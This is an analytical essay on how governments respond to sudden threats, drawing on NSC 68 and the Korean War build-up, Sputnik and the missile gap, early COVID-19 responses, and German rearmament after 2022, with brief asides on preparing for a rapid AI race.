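On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would find out whether it could build a hydrogen bomb. The same day he ordered the State and Defense departments to re-examine the country's aims in peace and war. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the review. His group first met on 8 February, circulated a draft 15 days later and sent Truman the finished paper, NSC 68, on 7 April.

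Nitze's group believed that Soviet leaders wanted to dominate Europe and Asia and would not settle for less unless their own system changed. The group expected the Soviet Union to have enough bombs and aircraft by 1954 to do terrible damage to the United States in a surprise attack. An American threat to answer an invasion of western Europe with nuclear weapons would then be much less credible, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. The West would need far more soldiers, tanks and aircraft to defend Europe without using nuclear weapons first. The group rejected carrying on as before, withdrawing from the world and starting a war, and favoured a rapid build-up instead.

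It also argued that the country could afford one. The Soviet Union was putting about 40% of its $65 billion economy into its armed forces and investment, while the United States was putting 22% of its $255 billion economy into its armed forces, foreign aid and investment. In an emergency the American share could rise above 50%, as it had in the Second World War. By the same figures, though, the United States was already spending more on its armed forces than the Soviet Union, about $15 billion a year compared with about $9 billion. Nitze's group replied that a dollar bought more fighting strength in the Soviet Union, where soldiers and workers lived on very little.

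NSC 68 contained no cost estimate. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had told the group to leave one out so that the government would settle its policy before arguing about the cost. Nitze privately expected spending of about $40 billion a year for four or five years, roughly three times the existing budget. In Drew's *NSC-68* (1994), a collection of the documents with commentary, Nitze recalls that senior officers could not at first imagine an increase of more than $5 billion.

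Acheson later wrote that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into a decision. Nitze denied this and said the group had simply tried to give the president a thorough assessment. But he conceded that some of the intelligence was badly inflated. The CIA had credited the Soviet army with about 175 divisions ready for combat. Analysts later found that only a third were at full strength, a third were at half strength, and the rest were little more than skeletons.

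### Who stood in the way

The secretary of defense, Louis Johnson, had promised Truman he would hold the military budget to about $13 billion, and he saw the review as a plot to break that promise. He ordered all contacts between the State Department and the armed forces to go through his office. When Nitze's group tried to brief him on 22 March, he lost his temper and ended the meeting in less than fifteen minutes. By the time he returned from a conference in The Hague, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the civilian heads of all three services had endorsed the paper, and he signed it too.

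Kennan and another leading Soviet specialist, Charles Bohlen, objected to the analysis itself. Bohlen thought Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, then holding their satellites, and only then spreading communism. Nitze changed some of the wording but never satisfied them. Kennan had also argued that two or three divisions of marines would be enough for the military side of containment.

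On 12 April, Truman sent NSC 68 to the NSC and asked what programmes it would require and how much they would cost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* describes this as a familiar way for a president to avoid choosing between two bad options. Paying for the build-up meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, and rejecting it would have let his opponents call him soft on communism. A committee began work on the costs on 2 May, with a deadline of 1 August.

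### The money after Korea

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. American leaders assumed that Moscow was behind the attack and feared that western Europe might be next. On 19 July Truman asked Congress to pay for a general military build-up as well as the war, and in late September Congress voted an extra $11.7 billion. Prices had risen while Congress deliberated. According to Time's *Background For War*, Senator Lyndon Johnson complained that because of the delay the country would get 750 fewer aircraft than the 5,300 it was supposed to buy.

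Truman approved the conclusions of NSC 68 on 30 September 1950, a year and a week after he announced the Soviet test and 97 days after North Korea invaded South Korea. In November Chinese troops drove the American-led forces back from the Chinese border. The Joint Chiefs then moved the target date for their planned force levels from 1954 to mid-1952, and Truman asked Congress for another $16.8 billion.

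Congress first gave the Defense Department $13.3 billion for fiscal 1951. It added $28.7 billion in six months, according to Truman's January 1951 budget message (Truman Library, 1951). By April, enacted and requested funding for fiscal 1951 totaled $47.6 billion, and Truman wanted $60.7 billion for fiscal 1952.

The armed forces could not spend the money nearly as fast. In a second message (Truman Library, 1951), Truman expected them to spend $19.4 billion in fiscal 1951 and $39.5 billion in fiscal 1952. The forces had more than doubled in size in the ten months since the invasion, helped by 520,000 reservists who already had some training. New aircraft and tanks took longer, and military spending did not peak until 1953.

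NSC 68 helped determine what the money was for. Without it, Congress might have paid for the war in Korea and little else. Nitze's group had already argued for a larger army in Europe and a stronger nuclear force, and in April 1951 Truman told Congress that his military budget was mainly meant to prepare for all-out war.

But the group had argued for a build-up without planning it. The committee on costs missed its August deadline. On 21 September it estimated that the whole programme would cost $35.3 billion in fiscal 1951 and $63.4 billion in fiscal 1953. In December Truman approved a revised version before the Defense Department had supplied new figures. If officials had priced the build-up in the winter of 1949, he could have sent Congress a complete programme in July. Standing plans for a sudden AI lead should therefore include cost estimates.

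### Whether the increase needed a war

Most historians think the United States adopted the military buildup proposed in NSC-68 because of the Korean War. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers NSC-68* suggests that without the invasion, the paper might have had only minor historical importance. The historian Samuel Wells saw strong evidence that Truman's administration would not have approved any major increase in defense spending without the war.

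Fordham disagrees, pointing out that Nitze and Leon Keyserling, an economist on Truman's staff, both wanted more military spending before the Soviet test, so neither the bomb nor China changed their minds. In his view, the officials around Truman changed more than the outside world did. Nourse resigned in November 1949 and Keyserling replaced him. Acheson replaced Kennan with Nitze in January. In March the State Department persuaded Truman to move Pace from the budget bureau to the army. By April 1950 most of the people who had argued for the cut had left or lost their influence.

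Truman also acted as if he had made up his mind. His staff planned a major speech on rearmament for early June. In May they dropped national health insurance and other popular proposals from their list of urgent legislation, apparently to make room for the defence programme. On 16 June, nine days before the invasion, Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, started work at the White House to help carry out NSC 68.

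Fordham makes a good case that Truman would have asked for more money even without the war, but it is much harder to believe that he would have asked for three times as much, or got it. On 23 May Truman told budget officials that the programme was "definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think". Congress was inclined to cut defence further, and an attempt to win over leading Republican senators had just collapsed because a Democratic committee chairman objected. Without the war, the budget would probably have gone up by a few billion dollars. The war made the increase much larger and silenced most of the opposition. This fits Tsebelis's model, in which even opponents accept large changes if the status quo is bad enough.

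### Why budgets stand still and then jump

Political scientists have found the same pattern in public spending generally. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, argue that it occurs because presidents and legislators can pay attention to only a few subjects at a time. They ignore most warnings about other subjects and leave those budgets much as they were. When a neglected subject finally gets their attention, they have years of warnings to catch up with, so they change its budget a lot at once.

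*A general empirical law of public budgets* (2009) tests this on many Western democracies. If each year's budget change were the sum of many small, independent adjustments, the changes would follow a bell curve, and fewer than one in a million would be five or more standard deviations from the average. The changes actually follow a power function, so their frequency falls much more slowly as they get larger. If the exponent were 2, for example, a change twice as large would be a quarter as common. Most budgets therefore barely change, but very large changes are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. The pattern holds in both parliamentary and presidential systems. Workman and Thomas (2024) note that researchers still disagree about how best to measure it.

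Limited attention is only part of the explanation. Institutions also add friction, because getting a proposal past officials, committees and votes takes effort. If a danger grows by one unit a month and a government acts only when its policy is 12 units behind, it will do nothing for a year and then make a change of 12 units. If it could act at 3 units behind, it would make a change of 3 units every three months. More friction makes policy changes rarer and larger, and leaves policy further behind the danger on average.

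A simpler explanation for the jumps is that the world itself changes suddenly. Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014), in *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, found that American government spending from 1791 to 2010 went through periods of steady growth separated by breaks associated with wars or economic collapse. Even a government that responded exactly in proportion to events would spend much more in a war.

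But wars cannot explain why policy changes in larger jumps in some parts of the same government than in others. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) compared several stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found more friction at the later stages in all three countries. This suggests that institutions make the jumps larger, whatever causes them.

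American policy between 1948 and 1950 fits this account well. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, tested an atomic bomb and gained a large ally in China, yet Truman's government still cut the defence budget. Then North Korea invaded South Korea, which few American planners had considered vital, and the budget more than tripled. The theory does not predict which warning will lead a government to spend more, or when. Officials who want more money can do little about the timing, but they can have a proposal ready.

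### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 84 kilograms and only sent radio signals, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A second, much heavier satellite followed a month later with a dog on board. The first American attempt to launch a satellite failed in December, when the rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras.

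| American response | Date | Days after Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| First American satellite in orbit | 31 January 1958 | 119 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) created | 7 February 1958 | 126 |
| Law creating the space agency NASA signed | 29 July 1958 | 298 |
| National Defense Education Act signed | 2 September 1958 | 333 |
| NASA opens | 1 October 1958 | 362 |

All of these steps built on something that already existed. The army launched the satellite with a rocket it had been testing since 1956. The defense secretary issued a directive to create ARPA, which paid for advanced military research. NASA opened with a working organisation because it took over an aeronautics agency that dated from 1915 and had about 8,000 employees and three large laboratories.

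The education act had the longest history. For years, supporters of federal money for education had failed to win it, largely because of disputes over racial segregation, church schools and federal control. Two Alabama Democrats, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, were working on student aid before Sputnik, and Elliott's subcommittee had already begun hearings. After the launch, they presented their proposal as a defence measure. They got the votes because of Sputnik, although the launch was not evidence that American students needed loans. The act provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

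Military spending rose much less than it had after Korea. President Dwight Eisenhower said that the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". The Gaither committee, which he had set up that spring, recommended in November 1957 that the country spend an extra $44 billion over five years, much of it on fallout shelters. Nitze had helped write this report too. Eisenhower rejected most of it, and defence spending rose by less than a tenth over the next two years. As in 1950, the analysis was ready when the shock came, but this time the president was the main opponent.

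### The missile gap

The Gaither committee had warned that the Soviet Union might soon have enough long-range missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. Politicians and journalists began to talk about a missile gap, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

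Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because American U-2 spy planes had photographed Soviet territory since 1956 and found no sign of a large missile force. But the flights had covered too little of the country to settle the question, and they were secret, so he could not use the photographs to reassure the public. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2.

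Better evidence came from Corona, a secret programme to photograph the Soviet Union from space, which Eisenhower had approved in February 1958, four months after Sputnik. After a dozen failures, a Corona satellite returned the programme's first film in August 1960, with pictures of more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights had covered. In September 1961 intelligence analysts cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, while the United States already had several dozen intercontinental missiles of its own.

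American analysts took nearly four years to correct the mistake, about four times as long as the United States had taken to create ARPA and NASA and pass the education act. During that time the fear of a gap was politically useful to Democrats who wanted to attack Eisenhower, to the air force, which wanted more missiles, and to Khrushchev, who wanted the West to overestimate him.

The American build-up continued despite the correction. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the next month Kennedy asked Congress to speed up missile production. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles. Kennedy had other reasons for the build-up, including a crisis over Berlin, so the mistaken estimate explains only part of that number.

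The research, satellites and student loans that followed Sputnik were worth having even though the gap was imaginary. The extra missiles are harder to justify, because the Soviet Union reacted to them. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the American lead, and in the later 1960s the Soviet Union built more than a thousand intercontinental missiles.

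## Government responses to the spread of COVID-19 in early 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over a new coronavirus on 30 January 2020, when countries outside China had reported only 98 cases. By the end of March, most rich countries had closed their schools and many had ordered people to stay at home. Governments usually act far more slowly than this. Many countries still acted too late to avoid a large first wave of deaths, because infections were doubling every few days.

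Almost every government faced the same danger within about two months, so researchers can compare how quickly well over a hundred of them responded. No arms race offers such a comparison. But a government that overreacted to the virus risked a recession, while one that overreacts to a rival state risks a war. Governments also had unusually good evidence about the virus. Scientists in China published its genetic sequence on 11 January, whereas no government can expect a rival to publish the design of its weapons.

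### From the first alarm to the lockdowns

Officials in Wuhan publicly reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on television that the disease passed from person to person, and three days later the authorities locked down Wuhan. The WHO's emergency committee could not agree that week on whether to recommend declaring an emergency, and recommended it only at its next meeting.

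The WHO's declaration of an international public health emergency on 30 January 2020 was its highest formal alert, but many governments did little until the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. By then 114 countries had reported a total of 118,000 cases. Italy had locked down two days earlier, and Spain, France and Britain followed within two weeks.

In *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response calls February 2020 a "lost month". It thinks most governments underestimated the threat and that, while they were unsure, waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting. Their choice was less foolish than it looks in hindsight, since many had bought large stocks of vaccine for the 2009 swine flu, which turned out to be mild. But other governments acted in January on the same information, and ordering tests and masks would have cost little if the danger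 had passed.

| Response | Counted from | Recognition lag | Decision lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan lockdown | First public notice, 31 December | 20 days | 3 days |
| South Korean testing | First case, 20 January | 7 days | 8 days |
| First British lockdown | WHO declaration, 30 January | 43 days | 10 days |
| Welsh autumn lockdown | Advice to ministers, 5 October | None | 18 days |

The Chinese authorities decided quickly once they admitted the problem. Before that, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease, and the city let a banquet for tens of thousands of families go ahead on 18 January. A dictatorship can concentrate its resources, as the Soviet Union did to build its atomic bomb, but it may learn of a danger late if officials are afraid to report bad news.

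South Korean health officials met with more than 20 medical companies a week after the country's first case and asked them to develop a test. They approved the first one on 4 February. Officials had mishandled an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, and the country had since changed its law to let them approve tests quickly in an emergency. *Why do democracies respond differently to COVID-19?* contrasts South Korea with the United States, which found its first case at almost the same time. The first American test kits were faulty, and regulators did not make it easier for other laboratories to use their own tests until 29 February.

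British scientific advisers first met about the virus on 22 January, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* of the public inquiry's report (Hallett, 2025). The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* adds that ministers knew up to 80% of the population could catch the virus in a reasonable worst case. They still aimed only to slow its spread. By 13 March it was clear that Britain had several times as many cases as ministers had thought and that hospitals might not cope. The government asked people to avoid contact with others on 16 March and ordered a lockdown a week later.

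By autumn 2020, ministers understood the virus far better than in March, but they were reluctant to close businesses again. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* criticises the Welsh government for waiting until 23 October to impose a two-week lockdown, 18 days after receiving advice that it needed tighter restrictions. The inquiry also thinks a short lockdown in England in late September or early October could have shortened the one that began on 5 November, or made it unnecessary.

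### What a week's delay cost

If infections double at a steady rate, the cost of waiting is:

infections after the delay = infections now × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

British advisers at first thought infections were doubling about every five days, and later about every three. A week's delay multiplies infections by 2.6 if they double every five days and by 5 if they double every three. Two weeks' delay multiplies them by 7 at the slower rate and by 25 at the faster one.

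The doubling time also determines how long a government has to respond. Suppose 1,000 people have the virus and hospitals can cope until 64,000 have it. That is six doublings, which take 30 days if infections double every five days and 18 days if they double every three. A government that needs 21 days to act would think from the slower estimate that it had nine days to spare, then learn from the new one that it would be three days late.

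At the faster rate, infections double every three days, so doubling the number of hospital beds would add only three days. Slowing the spread so that infections doubled every six days would lengthen the window from 18 days to 36. Similarly, if an AI lead doubled every two months, a rival that found a way to tolerate twice as large a gap would gain only two months.

According to modelling cited by the inquiry, locking down on or just after 16 March instead of 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, roughly half the total. In the United States, acting a week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by early May, according to a Columbia University estimate reported in Outside the Beltway's *83% of US COVID-19 Deaths Avoidable*.

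The formula implies that a week's delay accounted for 62 to 80% of the English deaths, rather than half. The share was probably lower because many people were already staying at home before the lockdown, which slowed the spread. This also makes all such estimates uncertain, because nobody knows how much further people would have changed their behavior without an order. *Managing Pandemics* (2023) uses data from 178 countries to estimate that lockdowns saved about 3.6 million lives in developed countries within 100 days, but other economists have found much smaller effects. Even if the smaller estimates are right, whatever slowed the virus would have saved more lives if it had started a week earlier.

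Acting earlier might also have allowed milder measures. The inquiry accepts that by 23 March Britain had to lock down, but thinks the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advice of 16 March had come sooner.

### Copying the neighbours

Rich countries had very different outbreaks, hospitals and populations, but most adopted the same measures at nearly the same time. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, studied 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. They looked at school closures, workplace closures, bans on public events, limits on movement and public information campaigns. Four of these five measures spread to about 80% of the countries within two weeks in March.

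The researchers estimated how various conditions changed the chance that a country without a measure would adopt it on a given day. Each additional country in the same region that had adopted the measure raised that chance by about 32% (95% confidence interval 13 to 54%). A country's own death rate was a poor predictor. Countries with more hospital beds per person acted later, perhaps because they thought they could cope.

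Neighbouring governments might have acted almost simultaneously without copying each other, because their outbreaks came at about the same time and they all saw the pictures from overcrowded Italian hospitals. Sebhatu and colleagues found much the same link between earlier adoptions and new ones after allowing for the WHO's announcement of 11 March, and adoptions in nearby countries seemed to matter more than those across the OECD as a whole. This makes imitation likely but doesn't prove it, because the number of earlier adopters can only rise over time, and most other reasons to act were growing too.

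Copying makes a decision easier, since ministers can tell voters that other countries have done the same. But it does not help when every country is waiting for another to go first. Sebhatu and colleagues also warn that some countries may have locked down too early or too late for their own outbreaks. Allies facing a powerful rival could likewise do little for months and then all adopt the first response one of them tries, whether or not it suits them.

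### Whether democracies were slower

In *Rights and Deaths*, Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020) examined how far the virus had spread before governments closed schools, banned public meetings, shut workplaces or imposed lockdowns. They found that democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies, and the most solidly democratic countries were particularly slow. Once enough lives were at risk, many democracies took the same measures anyway. Democracies also differed greatly from one another, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

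Sebhatu and colleagues also found that stronger democracies were slower to adopt measures, mainly school and workplace closures, but more likely to follow their neighbours. Each extra point on a 100-point index of democracy lowered the daily chance of adopting a measure by about 6%. This is weak evidence because the result was barely statistically significant and almost every country in the sample was a democracy.

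Other studies found that democracies responded sooner, or found no difference. Cronert, in *Democracy, State Capacity, and COVID-19 Related School Closures*, counted the days from the tenth confirmed case to school closures in 134 countries and found that democracies tended to close schools sooner. Cronert (2020) later extended the analysis to 166 countries and attributed the difference to competitive elections. Schmotz and Tansey (2023), in *Regime type and decisive responses to Covid-19*, ran 3,696 statistical models on 186 countries and 11 kinds of measure, from school closures to income support. They found almost no evidence that autocracies imposed restrictions faster or that democracies spent money sooner. Sorsa and Kivikoski's (2023) review of early research, *COVID-19 and democracy*, describes the findings on timing as mixed.

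Part of the disagreement comes from the date researchers count from. If two countries close their schools on 13 March, the one that found its first case on 25 January appears to have taken 48 days, and the one that found its first on 5 March only eight. Countries with many international travellers tended to find cases early, and many of those countries are rich democracies. *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?*, a study of more than 100 countries, found that more globalised countries reacted more slowly to their first confirmed case. A government that tests few people or hides its cases will also seem to respond quickly, because its first official case comes late.

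Schmotz and Tansey used the largest sample and measured response times from both starting points, so their finding of no clear difference deserves the most weight. Preparation seems to have mattered more than the type of government. The Independent Panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that recognised the threat early did much better than those that waited. Many of the early responders drew on plans made after earlier epidemics, especially SARS in 2003. The countries that contained the virus aggressively included the democracies South Korea and New Zealand as well as China and Vietnam.

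### Money, ventilators and vaccines

On 24 February the White House asked Congress for $2.5 billion to fight the virus. On 27 March President Donald Trump signed the CARES Act, worth about $2.2 trillion, almost 900 times as much. This was an even more extreme budget jump than the one that followed the invasion of South Korea. The Senate passed the act by 96 votes to 0, and it became law eight days after the Republican leader introduced the first version, compared with 60 days for Lend-Lease.

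The tax agency already had many people's bank details, so the first payments to households arrived in mid-April. Unemployment benefits took longer. Congress gave every claimant the same extra $600 a week because many states' old computer systems could not easily calculate a percentage of each person's former wages. Speed made fraud easier. Congress's auditors later estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

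Factories could not respond as fast as banks. In April the US government ordered 30,000 ventilators from General Motors, which finished the order around the start of September. That was fast for a carmaker that had never made a ventilator, but the first wave of deaths had peaked in April.

The American company Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March 2020. Britain became the first country to approve a fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after scientists published the sequence. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps.

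The American vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, began on 15 May. It paid companies to build production lines and make doses while trials were still under way, accepting that it might have to throw the doses away. This saved months without skipping any trials. The government had committed about $18 billion by the end of the year, less than 1% of the cost of the CARES Act. It had hoped for 300 million doses by January 2021 but had distributed only about 50 million by the end of that month.

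The scientific work behind the vaccines had started long before 2020. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA, the genetic material in both vaccines, so that it provoked less inflammation. Scientists later learned from research on MERS how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines target. The Pentagon's research agency, which the United States had created after Sputnik, began funding Moderna in 2013. Without this work, these vaccines could not have been produced by December 2020, however much governments spent that year.

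### Emergency powers

Governments could impose lockdowns quickly because ministers made the rules first and legislatures considered them later, if at all. In Britain, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told people on 23 March that they must stay at home, but police in England could not enforce the order until the health secretary signed regulations on 26 March, under a 1984 public health law. The House of Commons approved the regulations on 4 May, 39 days after they took effect. According to the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, Johnson also often sidelined his cabinet.

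Members of Parliament regained some control in the autumn, when a rebellion in Johnson's party forced ministers to promise votes in advance where possible. On 4 November the Commons approved the second English lockdown by 516 votes to 38, the day before it began. Parliament was sitting on 24 and 25 March, so it could probably have voted on the first lockdown without delaying it. The inquiry recommends time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to Parliament on how ministers use them.

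Before New Zealand's parliament adjourned in March, it set up a committee to question ministers, chaired by the opposition leader and with an opposition majority. The country's High Court ruled in August that the order to stay at home had been justified but had lacked a legal basis for its first nine days. Spain's Constitutional Court did not rule until July 2021, when it found by six votes to five that the government had used the wrong emergency power for its first lockdown. Both rulings came too late to affect the lockdowns, though they may restrain governments in the next emergency. Wisconsin's supreme court was quicker, striking down an extension of the state's stay-at-home order within a month.

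Some governments used the emergency to escape checks on their power. PRIO's *Coronavirus and the (Wannabe) Dictators* calls Hungary the most famous of the countries that passed emergency laws with few limits and no expiry date. On 30 March its parliament, where Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party had a two-thirds majority, let him rule by decree indefinitely. His government ended that state of emergency in June but declared another in November.

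Most established democracies gave up their emergency powers or brought them back under control. Studies reviewed by Sorsa and Kivikoski found that countries with a stronger rule of law were less likely to become less democratic during the pandemic, and that Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain maintained accountability better where they already had strong ways of enforcing it. One of these studies, covering 180 countries, found that weak, poorly prepared democracies were considerably more likely to declare a state of emergency than dictatorships or strong, well-prepared democracies.

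## German rearmament after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and three days later the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, announced a €100 billion fund for Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr. Both chambers of parliament approved it by 10 June. Orders for weapons did not rise much until late 2023, and Germany presented the first of its new F-35 fighter jets in September 2026. Germany took three years to agree on a lasting increase in its defence budget because the governing parties wanted a stronger army but could not settle who should pay for it.

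### The special fund

Scholz told a special Sunday session of the Bundestag, the lower house, that the invasion was a watershed in European history. In the *Policy statement by Olaf Scholz, Chancellor of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2022), he promised to spend more than 2% of GDP on defence every year. Germany had spent about 1.53% in 2021, when its defence budget was €47 billion, according to Eurasia Review's *Germany Boosts Defense Spending In Response To Russia's War On Ukraine*. Many members of the governing parties first heard the figure of €100 billion in the speech. Scholz had blocked a commitment to a larger defence budget as finance minister in 2019, according to 9DASHLINE's *Scholz's €100 billion surprise*.

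Germany took three days to recognize the threat, counting from the 2022 invasion, or eight years counting from 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and Germany kept buying Russian gas.

Arranging the money was harder because, since 2009, the German constitution has limited the federal government's structural deficit, the part not caused by a weak economy, to 0.35% of GDP a year, or roughly €13 billion in 2022. To borrow €100 billion on top of that, Scholz needed a constitutional amendment, which required a two-thirds majority in both chambers. His coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and the small, pro-business Free Democrats had 416 of the 736 seats in the Bundestag and needed 491 votes, so the conservative opposition, the CDU/CSU, could block the amendment.

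The conservatives' leader, Friedrich Merz, supported the fund from the first day but bargained for three months over its terms. The Greens wanted to spend some of the money on cyber security and civil protection, while Merz insisted that all of it go to the Bundeswehr. He largely got his way, and on 3 June the Bundestag passed the amendment by 567 votes to 96.

| Step | Date | Days after the invasion |
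|---|---|---|
| Scholz announces the special fund | 27 February 2022 | 3 |
| Second chamber approves the fund | 10 June 2022 | 106 |
| Germany orders 35 F-35 fighters | 14 December 2022 | 293 |
| First new IRIS-T air-defence unit enters service | 4 September 2024 | 923 |
| Coalition collapses | 6 November 2024 | 986 |
| Second chamber approves the debt-limit reform | 21 March 2025 | 1,121 |
| Germany presents its first F-35 | 18 September 2026 | 1,667 |

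### Slow orders

The defence ministry spent none of the €100 billion in 2022. It had few contracts ready to sign, and its procurement office was used to small budgets and long negotiations. The Bundestag's budget committee must also approve every contract worth more than €25 million.

For *Fit for war in decades*, a Kiel Institute for the World Economy study, Wolff, Burilkov and colleagues (2024) collected every military purchase the German defence ministry had announced since January 2020. They found no meaningful increase in purchases in the first year and a half after the invasion. From March 2022 to July 2024 the ministry placed orders worth €89.9 billion, or about €3.1 billion a month, compared with about €1.8 billion a month in the 26 months before. Some of the new orders only replaced weapons Germany had given to Ukraine. For land forces, purchases from the regular budget fell by half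 as the ministry moved them to the special fund.

The study became famous for its estimates of how long Germany would need to regain the stocks it had in 2004. At the current rate of orders, it would have as many combat aircraft again in 2038, as many tanks in 2066 and as many howitzers in 2121. These dates are poor forecasts. Wolff and colleagues call them illustrative, and they chose 2004 without any military analysis of what Germany needs. Single contracts can also change the dates greatly. Germany had 339 tanks in 2021, about 2,060 fewer than in 2004. In the two and a half years after the invasion it ordered 123 more, 105 of them in July 2024. Without the July order, the same method would have given a wait of about 286 years for tanks instead of 42.

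Wolff and colleagues estimate that in less than three months, Russian factories could produce as many tanks as Germany owned in 2021. Many of these are refurbished Soviet tanks, and Russia will eventually run out of old tanks to refurbish, though not before 2026. Germany would fight alongside its allies, but Burilkov, Bushnell and colleagues (2025) found in *Fit for war by 2030?* that Russia was still producing more of several types of weapon than four European countries combined. They think European production would have to rise about fivefold to shift the balance decisively in Europe's favour.

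The government responded to such criticism by saying that procurement was already speeding up. Boris Pistorius, who became defence minister in January 2023, told his officials to put speed first. In 2024 the ministry sent the budget committee 97 contracts above the €25 million threshold, up from 55 the year before. The government could fairly say that procurement had changed, and the Kiel data also show orders rising from late 2023. But the later increase does not excuse the ministry for failing to use the available money in the first 18 months.

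Later critics complained more about what Germany was buying. In May 2026, another Kiel study found that Britain and Poland put larger shares of their defence budgets into modern weapons than Germany did, according to Table.Media's *Kiel report* (2026). Pistorius rejected similar complaints that September (Höller, 2026, *German defense minister sees smooth sailing in parliament*). He called the newest Leopard tank a high-tech system and announced the ministry's first funding programme for civilian universities and institutes working on defence technology, including AI.

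Germany got equipment fastest when it bought systems already in production. It ordered six IRIS-T air-defence systems in June 2023, while the manufacturer was building the same system for Ukraine, and the first entered service 15 months later. If the 26-month window of a fast AI race had begun on the day of the invasion, it would have ended in April 2024, before that first system arrived.

### Why nobody wanted to pay

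The special fund was supposed to supplement a growing regular defence budget. But the regular budget hardly grew, and by 2024 it had fallen to about 1.2% of GDP. Germany reached 2% only by drawing on the fund, which would run out around 2027 and leave a gap of at least 0.8% of GDP, or roughly €35 billion a year.

Every party in the coalition agreed that the gap had to close. The Free Democrats, whose leader Christian Lindner was finance minister, refused to raise taxes or loosen the debt limit, and wanted to cut other spending, such as welfare. The Social Democrats and Greens refused to pay for weapons with social cuts and preferred to borrow. In the summer of 2024 Pistorius asked for over €6 billion more for the following year and got about €1.2 billion.

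In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen (1989) modeled this kind of deadlock to explain why governments let deficits and inflation continue for years after everyone knows they must stop. In the model, two groups both want the problem solved, but whichever gives in first will bear more than half of the cost. Each group knows how much it suffers from the delay but can only guess how much the other does, so both have a reason to hold out in the hope that the other will give in first, as in the contests between animals that biologists call wars of attrition. Alesina and Drazen therefore reject the idea that such governments are simply irrational.

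A group gives in when:

cost of waiting a little longer = chance that the rival gives in during that time × saving if it does

Suppose the total cost is €30 billion and the loser has to bear 80% of it. The winner then pays €6 billion instead of €24 billion, saving €18 billion. If another month of delay costs a party €0.9 billion, it should hold out as long as it sees more than a 5% chance that its rival will give in that month. If the loser bore only 60%, the winner would save €6 billion and the threshold would rise to 15%. With an equal split, neither party would gain by waiting. The expected delay therefore grows as the split becomes more unequal.

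With each month that passes without a concession, both sides also learn that the other is tougher than they had hoped. Eventually one of them decides that waiting is no longer worthwhile and accepts terms it could have had at the start.

Anything that makes the delay easier to live with also prolongs it, as the special fund did for the German coalition. The fund let the government meet its 2% defence spending promise while putting off the argument about taxes, cuts and debt, so for two years no party suffered much from refusing to compromise.

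### The end of the coalition

The delay did much more harm after November 2023, when the Constitutional Court ruled, in a case the conservatives had brought, that the government had acted unlawfully by moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The coalition had been using that money to avoid choosing between its members' priorities. It managed to agree on a budget for 2024 but could not close a gap of several billion euros in the 2025 budget.

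On 6 November 2024 Scholz asked Lindner to declare an emergency because of the war in Ukraine, which would have let the government borrow beyond the limit. Lindner refused, Scholz dismissed him, and the Free Democrats left the government. The quarrel was about welfare, climate policy and the stagnant economy as well as defence. The split left Germany without a majority government the day after Donald Trump won the American presidential election, when doubts about American protection were growing.

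Alesina and Drazen list three features that delayed reforms tend to share, and the German dispute clearly has two of them. The parties agreed on the aim but not on who should bear the cost. The eventual reform also closely resembled earlier failed attempts, such as Pistorius's call in the spring of 2024 to exempt defence from the debt limit. The third is that one side usually becomes politically dominant and makes the other pay. This fits poorly, because the conservatives won the election of February 2025 and then gave up their position on debt.

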